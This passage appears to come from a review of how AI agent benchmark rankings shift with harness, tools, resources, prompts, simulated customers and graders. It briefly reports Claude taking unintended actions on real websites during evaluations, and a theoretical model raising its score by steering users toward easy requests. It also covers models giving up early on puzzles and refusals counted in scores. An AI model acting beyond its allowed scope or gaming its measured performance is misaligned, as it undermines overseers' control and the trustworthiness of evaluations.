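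### Medicine and laboratory science

Wang and colleagues tested five freely downloadable models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks: calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and handling insurance cases in a browser. They ran every pairing of model and harness three times, so they could separate the interaction between the two from chance, which is impossible with one run per pairing. In the *MedicalHarness* results, the model accounts for 58% of the variance in average scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between reruns for 18%.

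On the calculations and the patient histories, the harnesses mainly affected whether a model answered at all. The same model's answer rate differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. In the harness ZeroClaw, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations, so a low score there reflects unfinished work more than poor arithmetic.

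No harness was best for every model and every kind of task. Wang and colleagues compared the leading harness with the runner-up for each of the five models on each of four kinds of task, and only two of the 20 leads were clearly larger than chance would produce. When they counted all five models, model variance was larger than harness variance for every kind of task. With only the three models in their main table, harness variance was 1.45 times model variance for the patient histories.

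*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the strongest interaction between model and harness. It tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 experimental science tasks built around real laboratory data.

| Mean score out of 100 | Codex | Claude Code | Change from Codex to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
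| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | +6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | +14.1 |

The two harnesses have the same average to within a tenth of a point, so comparing averages would show almost no harness effect. Yet GLM-5.3-Flash is a close second in one harness and last in the other. Harness variance is only about half of model variance, so this grid counts against Zhang and colleagues by the test they proposed in May. It still supports their main point, that a ranking of models can depend on the harness.

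### Why the grids disagree

The table below repeats this calculation for several of the grids, with ratios computed from the scores or variance shares that each study published. The third column gives the difference between the best and worst models after averaging each model's scores over the harnesses.

| Grid | Models and harnesses | Distance between models (points) | Harness variance ÷ model variance |
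|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, three leading models | 3 × 5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2026 | 3 × 3 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Yao and colleagues, eight strongest models | 8 × 7 | 4.9 | 0.95 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 8.5 | 0.22 |
| *SciWorkBench* | 4 × 2 | 14.3 | 0.53 |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 10 × 7 | 17.9 | 0.55 |
| Liu and Han, 445 tasks | 4 × 3 | 24.8 | 0.06 |
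| Koc and colleagues, eleven models | 11 × 5 | 43.7 | 0.04 |

The ratio tends to be high where the models' scores are close together and low where they are far apart, mostly because model variance is its denominator. In each of two pairs of rows, both rows come from the same study, with the same harnesses and tasks. Removing the weaker models raises the ratio from 0.04 to 2.2 in one pair and from 0.55 to 0.95 in the other. Results from *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, fit this pattern, with scores spanning 4.9 points across five harnesses when the model was fixed and 16.8 points across twelve models when the harness was fixed.

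The harness tends to account for more of the difference in scores between models of nearly equal ability, but only because little else separates them. For somebody choosing between two leading models, a lead of a point or two in an unfamiliar harness therefore means very little. This pattern gives no reason to think that a good harness can make up for a much weaker model.

The choice of models is only part of the explanation. In the May grid, the average score rose by 10 points from the minimal to the full harness, a larger gap than between any two harnesses in *ShellBench* or *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Like the minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent adds every earlier step to the model's input without summarising, yet it was competitive with the larger products. The smaller gaps between finished products therefore cannot be explained by all of them having the features that the minimal harness lacks.

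The step limit may be part of the answer. Runs in the May grid ended after 50 steps, and models in the minimal harness often ran out of steps. In Liu and Han's runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems and 104 in Claude Code, but it resolved about the same number of tasks in both. A harness that wastes steps lowers scores much more when the step limit is tight. Running the same grid under a tight limit and a loose one would test this directly, but no one has yet done so.

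### Home advantage

The grids only partly support the idea that models do best in their own developer's harness, as they should if they were trained in it. In the *ShellBench* table above, both OpenAI models scored 7 or 8 points below their own averages in Claude Code, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly above its own. But the OpenAI models did no better in Codex, OpenAI's harness, than in Hermes, and Fable's best score was also in Hermes. Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the others.

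Training on a single harness can still greatly lower a model's scores in others. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models tuned on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the untuned models varied far less. Large commercial models may have seen enough different harnesses to avoid this, but their developers rarely describe the training in enough detail to check.

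### Success and cost

In several of the grids, harnesses differed more in cost per task than in success rate. Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task with GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and chance could explain the difference in success. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi. In *ShellBench*, an average attempt cost 29 cents in Pi and 53 cents in OpenClaw, though success rates were almost identical. Spending more did not reliably improve success. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks.

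Cost also depends on the pairing of model and harness. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. GLM-5.3-Flash took a similar number of steps in both, so it cost more to run in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took so many more steps in mini-SWE-agent that this harness, the lightest, used the most tokens. Some models cost almost the same in every harness. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cost 42 cents per attempt on the hardest tasks in Claude Code and 39 cents in each of the others.

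When a benchmark limits spending, these differences in cost become differences in score. If a run ends when its budget runs out, a model in a wasteful harness will leave more tasks unfinished, so the limit may change the ranking.

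## Experiments that change one tool, material or instruction

A change of harness changes several things at once, so Inkling's lower score in Pi does not show which difference cost the points. To find out what one condition contributes, a researcher changes or removes only that condition and runs the same model on the same tasks again. The effect of condition $c$ on model $M$ is

$$E_c(M)=S(M,\text{with }c)-S(M,\text{without }c)$$

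The ranking can change only if this effect differs between models.

Small effects may only be variation between reruns. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked, even though the setup was the same.

Removing one condition at a time can also underestimate how much that condition matters if the model has a substitute. A model that loses its file editor can edit files through the shell, so its score may barely change, but if it loses both it cannot do the task. The pilots Hutchins studied had their speeds on a card and on two dials, and a study that took away only the card would have underestimated how much they relied on written speeds.

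### Exam questions with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on it twice. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* that reproduces the results. A gain of 7.9 points on so many questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

"With tools" covers several changes, however. The model could search the web, open pages and run code. The harness also condensed the model's input every 50,000 tokens so that it could work through up to three million tokens on a question, and some of the gain may come from this longer working time. Web search could also lead the model to the answers, because the exam's questions and answers circulate online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript, and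 marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up.

That comparison includes only one model, so it shows that the score changed but not whether the ranking of models would. It also shows why comparing one model with tools to another without them would be misleading. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, and Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* quotes 59.0% without tools for Claude Fable 5. The 15-point difference reflects both a newer model and the addition of tools. Even two scores "with tools" may involve different tools. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, so later internal runs may have had different tools from earlier ones.

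On some tests, tools affect scores far more than the choice between leading models does. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports results on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real PDF documents. Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8%, against 24.9% for GPT-5.5, the previous best. With an internal harness the pass rate rose to 72.7%, and with Python tools to 87.6%.

Claude Fable 5's ranking did change when evaluators changed how they handled refusals. The model declines some questions for safety reasons, and an evaluator can pass those to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when refused questions went to Opus 4.8 and dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures. In an independent test on Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%. If all the refusals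 counted as wrong, it answered about 58% of the remaining questions correctly, close to the 59.0% quoted above.

### Writing out every move

People had solved the Tower of Hanoi faster with coffee cups than with oranges. In 2025 the puzzle became the subject of a dispute about reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave these models puzzles of increasing difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi. Beyond a certain difficulty, accuracy collapsed completely. As the puzzles became harder still, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens to spare. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have limits in exact computation and fail to use explicit algorithms.

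The models had to list every move, and each extra disk roughly doubles the list. A puzzle with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated ten tokens per move, which gives the largest puzzle that fits into an output limit of $L$ tokens:

$$N_{\max}\approx\log_2\frac{L}{10}$$

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, this is 12 or 13 disks. In an earlier draft, Lawsen had put it at six or seven by assuming that models repeat the whole list at every step, but corrected this after readers objected. The correction considerably weakens the case against Apple. Most models failed before nine disks, which need only 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, so the token limit cannot explain the collapse. Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early, and one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

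Lawsen then changed the instruction to ask for a Lua program that prints the moves, instead of the moves themselves. Listing the moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, while the models wrote their programs in under 5,000. All four models or model families that Lawsen tested, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, were very accurate, though in only a small number of trials.

Apple's prompt requires a model to carry out a long procedure without a mistake, whereas the other lets it reproduce a solution from memory, because programmers have published solutions to this puzzle for decades. Neither prompt can rank the models on large puzzles, because nearly all of them fail with Apple's prompt and nearly all succeed with the other. Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the grading program still counted them as failures.

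Later studies have found that both sides were partly right. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens per answer. No model reached the limit, and the paper concluded that token constraints were not the main cause of failure.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that models stop early. They gave six models puzzles with up to 12 disks, all of which fitted within the output limits, and had a panel of language models look for statements in the reasoning such as "exceeds my capacity". They call this pattern "context anxiety" and found it in 73% of the failures of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% of those of DeepSeek R1, but only 11% of those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% of those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the remaining failures, the models attempted the puzzle and got it wrong. The demand for a full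 list therefore disadvantages some models more than others.

Removing the obstacle helped less than one might expect from these percentages. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such statements. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of detected statements fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which would be one extra puzzle in 30. With five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. The model had apparently been giving up mostly on puzzles it could not have solved anyway. On an unrelated task, finding the shortest path through a small grid, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0%, but training on unfiltered correct solutions also raised it to 23.3%.

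Organising the work differently has since overcome that limit. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The models whose performance collapsed in Apple's study had to produce the entire solution in one answer.

### A ready-made solver and a few extra words

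The Hanoi dispute involved a comparison of two prompts on a puzzle whose solution is well known. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used randomly generated puzzles in which the model must turn one ordering of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. Twelve models were tested under several conditions, three of which changed the prompt or the tools. One prompt encouraged the model to reason at greater length, another gave the number of swaps in the shortest solution, and the third condition let the model call a program that finds the shortest solution.

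The table gives averages over three runs for seven of the models, on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps.

| Puzzles solved (%) | Unaided | Encouraged to reason longer | Told the number of swaps | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 45.9 | 93.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 41.3 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8 | 28.5 | 33.4 | 87.9 |
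| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6 | 25.3 | 29.8 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 19.0 | 22.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.2 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 76.1 |

The encouragement added about a point at most, which could be chance. Knowing the number of swaps added four to seven points. Neither changed the order of the models. The solver more than doubled every score, but only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5 changed places, by half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

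The puzzle measures a different ability when models have the solver, even though their order stays stable. The solver does the reasoning. The model only has to describe the puzzle to it in the right format and copy out the result, and Guo, Wu and Yiu trace the remaining failures to mistakes in those steps. The condition resembles giving a model the finished Google Books code in the Open Library task. The two rankings are nearly the same because the models that reason better also happen to make fewer formatting mistakes. The rankings might diverge if the models differed less in general strength.

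A fairer test of a tool lets the model work out how to use it. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) ask a model to reconstruct a hidden logical formula term by term. At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and a batch of new data, which together are enough to find the next term. It first has to calculate what the known terms contribute to each data point and cancel that out. This takes more calculation as the number of known terms grows.

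Without tools, models became much worse at finding the next term as the formula grew, and smaller models broke down earlier than leading ones. Koplow and colleagues did not see the same collapse in either group when the models could write and run their own code. The code supplied no missing facts, but it carried out the long calculations in which models accumulate errors when they work token by token, much as number tokens on a table helped Guthrie's participants add. Because smaller models break down earlier, a test with medium-length formulas would separate them from leading models more sharply without code than with it.

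### Memory and processing power

The prompt doesn't show some of the conditions an evaluator supplies, such as how much memory and processing power the container gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports runs of one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six resource settings. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line jobs. This is about as close as an evaluation of agents can get to changing a single condition.

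The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Under the strictest setting, the container got exactly that amount, and the computer shut it down if it used more. Under the loosest setting, which had no cap, the score was 6 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

The engineers also identified two separate causes. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended resources, the share of attempts ending in infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommendation, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. With that much memory, models could succeed with methods that were otherwise impossible, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

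A task that involves fitting a statistical model shows how a memory limit could affect a ranking. Some models first install the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only what Python already includes, so the limit doesn't affect them. In Anthropic's tests, changing the limit moved the scores of several Claude models in the same direction but by different amounts, so the gaps between them changed. Anthropic does not report a reversal in their ranking, and it did not rigorously test other companies' models.

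The effect depends on how much memory the tasks need. When the engineers raised the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems to five times the baseline, with ten attempts per problem, the score rose by only 1.54 points.

Materials can also change unintentionally. In 2026 the Terminal-Bench team corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on software downloaded from the internet that had changed since the team built the benchmark. Eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests required a different dialect, Spark SQL. Most of the pairings of model and harness that the team tested scored higher on the corrected version, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1%. Unequal gains change the gaps between systems,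 but because the team corrected all 28 tasks together, the total scores do not show how much of the gains came from correcting the resource limits.

### Time and length of reasoning

A time limit can affect one model but not others. For version 4.0 of its benchmark, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to choose resource settings that would not influence scores, and gave every task eight hours. Leading models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens across its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and also hit the output length limit. The team had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, and thinks that doing so might have helped. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore be due to limits that only Sonnet 5 reached.

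With many models, the evaluator can also choose how much the model reasons before each action. *TuringSpace* (2026) introduced 125 interactive tasks modelled on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and tested four models on them at every available level of reasoning effort. More effort improved the scores of only some models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 29.6% and 33.6% at every level, a difference of five tasks.

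So the choice of effort level changes the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and any model that benefits from more reasoning. In a wider comparison of ten models at medium effort, the stronger models reasoned much longer on hard tasks than on easy ones, while the weaker models reasoned almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones. The stronger models did not reason more overall. A tight limit on total tokens would presumably hurt the weaker models more, because they use a larger share of their tokens on easy tasks, but the *TuringSpace* experiments did not impose one.

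### The plan in the prompt

SWE-agent, the harness in the Open Library example, includes a short plan in its default prompt that tells the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the result with tests. The model can ignore the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) removed or altered the plan and recorded what the models did and whether they succeeded. They tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

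To measure how closely a run followed the plan, they calculated three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $a$, is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. The second, $b$, is the share whose first appearances are in the right order, and the third, $f$, falls when the model does things that are not in the plan. Overall compliance is their geometric mean:

$$\text{compliance}=(a\cdot b\cdot f)^{1/3}$$

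One run included all four phases and nothing else, but the model tried to reproduce the bug before looking through the code. Three of the four phases were in order, so its compliance was $(1\times 0.75\times 1)^{1/3}\approx 0.91$.

Without the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still took many of its steps, presumably because they had learned a similar routine in training, and their scores fell only slightly. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code and changed it, with little testing. DeepSeek-R1's score fell substantially, although, when given the plan, it had followed it less closely than any other model did. This result fits Suchman's comparison of a plan to a map well, since a traveller who leaves the marked route can still use the map to stay oriented. Vera and Simon could equally say that the plan was one input to the model's strategy.

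The plan sometimes did harm. Each model solved between 11 and 34 tasks only without it. Liu and colleagues inspected these runs and found that, with the plan, the models had written faulty tests to reproduce the bug and then kept changing their code to pass them. Without the plan, they skipped this step and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model could sometimes fix the bug this way because it had seen the solution in training.

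The altered plans also affected the models differently. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out the final check, while DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip that check anyway, lost little. Adding an instruction to run the project's existing tests barely changed the scores of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran them, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's score. Repeating the plan every five steps raised every model's success rate. The gaps between models therefore depended on the plan, but the study mainly compares each model's own results under different plans and does not establish that changing the plan would reverse a ranking.

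Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. The evidence is weakest for DeepSeek-R1, whose score dropped the most. When they deleted the phase about reproducing the bug from the plan, the model wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 runs, which the harness eventually ended. Its lower score therefore reflects both the missing advice and the way a small edit to the prompt disrupted its use of tools.

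Chance accounts for some of the smaller effects. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found that between 19% and 42% of the tasks, depending on the model, had inconsistent outcomes. When they counted only tasks with consistent outcomes, the number that a model solved only without the plan fell to between 4 and 16. Some of these may still be due to chance, because a model that fails a task three times can still solve it on the fourth attempt.

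All these edits changed advice about how to work and left the description of the bug intact. Removing information can lower scores much more, as it did when Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the problem statement. That shorter text is closer to what a user might write, but the experiment covered only one model, so it does not show whether short requests would change a ranking. It also does not show how much of the loss a model could recover by asking a simulated user questions.

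## Experiments that change who does what: users, helpers and checkers

When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the problem statement, it had nobody to ask for the missing details. Benchmark designers have to decide who states the goal, who answers questions, who acts and who checks the result, but they seldom present these as choices. The table compares the Open Library task with two customer service benchmarks, *τ-bench* by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) and its successor, *τ²-Bench* by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025).

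| Role | Open Library task | τ-bench | τ²-bench, telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the goal | Written instructions | Simulated customer | Simulated customer |
| Answers questions | Nobody | Simulated customer | Simulated customer |
| Acts | The model | The model | The model and the simulated customer |
| Checks the result | Hidden tests | A program that inspects the shop's or airline's database and the model's replies | A program that inspects the final state of the phone and the account |

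### Letting the model ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested how much a model can recover by asking for missing details. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which removed many code snippets and error messages. Six models then worked in three settings: with the full issue, with the short issue and nobody to ask, and with the short issue and a simulated user. The simulated user had the full issue and answered only from the information it was given.

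Every model did better when it could ask questions, by up to 74% in relative terms, but none matched the score it got with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of that score, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

Letting models ask questions may also reveal differences between models that otherwise perform alike. Qwen 3 Coder does about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the ordinary benchmark, but when the issues are short and the models can question a user, the published figures work out at about 55% for Qwen and 62% for Claude. Sometimes the user told Qwen where a file was, and Qwen searched the code for it anyway. The size of the gap is uncertain because single runs of the same system can differ by several points.

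The prompt in this experiment required the models to ask questions, because they hardly ever did otherwise. The results therefore show how well models use answers, but give little evidence of whether they would notice that they need them. In a separate test of whether models notice, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling short issues from complete ones, with 89% and 84% accuracy. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may ask more readily. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a real user might not.

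### A simulated customer

In *τ-bench*, the simulated customer works from an instruction that the agent never sees. One instruction describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has database tools and a policy document with the shop's rules. It passes if the database ends up exactly as expected and its replies contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

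This check works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instruction did not say how Davis wanted to pay, the simulated customer might choose differently each time, and the program could mark a good result as wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore kept rewriting the instructions after trial runs until they found no ambiguity.

The model that plays the customer can affect the agent's score. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and tried seven models as the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4%, with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer, to 79.6%. The other six customers gave scores of 72.0% or more, so GPT-5.4-mini accounts for about half of that range. They ran each task once per customer.

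The customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, against their instructions. One opened the conversation with a name and phone number. Giving information early hardly changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs, so the test can get easier without the score changing.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a similar effect with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Other benchmarks may be less sensitive to the choice of simulated user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's scores had a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 2.2 points across simulated users.

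Published evaluations do not always use the same model to play the customer. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, while *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between such scores may therefore reflect the customer as well as the agent, and possibly the harness.

### Real people as customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The people sent short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and they were less polite and gave fewer details at a time.

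A simulator can lower the score without being more realistic. The agent scored lower with four models that developers had specially trained to imitate people than it did with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following their role instructions. One of the models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

The participants also judged the outcomes, which added a second check to the program's. They judged 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it had marked as passes to be failures or only partial successes. It is not obvious which verdict is right, because a customer cannot see whether the agent changed the correct record, and the program does not distinguish partial success from complete failure.

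Seshadri and colleagues ran a smaller test with people, using 18 retail tasks and GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks so that success with a simulated customer would average 50%. Average success with participants in the United States was close to that, at 45.2%, but the simulated runs didn't accurately predict which tasks would be hard with people. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of the five. Selection probably explains part of the rise from 0% to 30.8%, because the agent may fail some tasks five times by chance and would do better on them in any new set of runs. Selection less easily explains the fall from 60% to 39.0%.

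The success rate was also higher with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A benchmark with one simulated customer cannot measure such differences.

### When a better model attracts harder requests

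Both studies paired people with only one agent, so they don't show whether real customers would change the ranking of agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) shows that simulated customers can. When researchers planted faults in simulators, such as favouritism towards certain agents, scores and ranks could change substantially while the available diagnostics barely changed. Because the faults were deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how often they occur by accident.

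Real users could also change a ranking by changing what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 people ask each of two models for a routine email. Both models write a usable email 90% of the time. But Model A's emails are mostly generic, so most of its users come back with another routine request. Model B's are mostly excellent, so most of its users trust it with something harder.

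| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests it receives | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 10 routine, 80 difficult |
| Success on second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Model B is as good or better on every kind of request, but has the lower average. In general, a model's score with live users is

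$$\text{live score}(A)=\sum_q p_A(q)\,S(A,q)$$

where $S(A,q)$ is its success rate on requests of type $q$ and $p_A(q)$ is the share of such requests among those that users bring to it. A fixed benchmark uses the same shares for every model. With live users, the model's own answers affect the shares, and a model could even raise its average by steering people towards easy requests.

This result is theoretical, and Li chose the numbers to produce a reversal. Li also proves that the ranking does not reverse if one model's lead on identical requests is larger than the combined effect of how much the requests shift and how unevenly the new model performs across them.

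### Dividing the actions

In *τ²-Bench*, the customer also has tools. For example, a customer without mobile data may need the agent to enable roaming on the account. But only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the simulated phone, so the agent has to get the customer to do it.

Since the customer is also a language model, the benchmark can be used to measure how dividing work between two agents affects the result. Barres and colleagues compared this division of work with giving a single agent all the tools. Sharing the work lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points, to 42%. The gap between the two models was about 15 points when each worked alone and 8 when each had to guide a customer. o4-mini scored higher in both cases, and with 114 tasks the change in the gap could be due to chance.

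An agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success, so some of its advantage may come from better instructions rather than from the division of labour. Success also fell on longer tasks when one agent did everything, so communication was not the only obstacle.

In the cockpits that Hutchins studied, dividing the work added a second trained person who could check it. The simulated customer in this experiment knows less than the agent and only carries out requests. Whether a second participant helps probably depends on what that participant knows and is allowed to question, but the experiment did not vary either of these.

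### Work that the harness does for the model

The harness can also do part of the agent's job. Zhang and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. The standard harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the records. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

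The checker was faulty as well. It graded the format of the submission and the agent's own report, but didn't compare the records with the correct ones, so a set of invented records scored as high as the real set. When Zhang and colleagues let the model make the decisions and checked the content of the records, eight models scored between 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) and zero (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B) on a scale from 0 to 1.

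Either change alone would have left the differences between models hidden or wrongly graded. A better checker would not have helped with the old harness, because the models' submissions were identical. The new arrangement also requires the model to write out the whole cleaned set of records, so some of the lowest scores may reflect copying failures rather than poor decisions.

### Members of the public with medical questions

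In the best-known comparison of models alone with people using them, Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the medical scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A version of the study appeared in 2025, so the models date from that year or earlier.

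The two figures measure performance on different tasks. A model tested alone gets a complete description of the case, while a model helping a person gets only what that person mentions. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute most of the drop to information that people left out or misreported.

Information can also get lost when the user reads the reply. Hua and colleagues sent ChatGPT a short message about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The reply began with common symptoms of food poisoning and advice on fluids and bland food. A question about other medical conditions came only at the end. A patient with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection might stop reading before that question and never mention it, although vomiting and a missed injection together can be an emergency.

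The SymptomAI study offers newer evidence on how much the interview matters, though it is not a replication. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of an agent based on Gemini. The basic version let users decide what to say. The other four collected more information, either with standard medical questions or over a minimum number of turns. The researchers counted a version as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis the user later reported receiving from a clinician.

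The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the basic one. Versions that asked standard questions reached 77.5% and those that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and everyone used an AI agent, so the study cannot show whether people were better off with one. It does show that the same underlying model did better when instructed to act as an interviewer.

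Models released since Bean and colleagues' study don't always take on that role by themselves. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave three models four scripted cases that began with vague messages. Without special instructions, 9 of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With a short instruction to ask first, none did. But the instruction did not ensure that the models asked the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three asked about chronic illness or medication at the start. Each model attempted each case only once per condition, so this is closer to a demonstration than a measurement.

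People with a model sometimes do better than they did in Bean and colleagues' study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with a control group who could not. The novices with models did better on seven of eight benchmarks, but the models alone often outscored them. So even when a model helps people, its own score can be a poor predictor of what they achieve with it.

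### Comparing models with people

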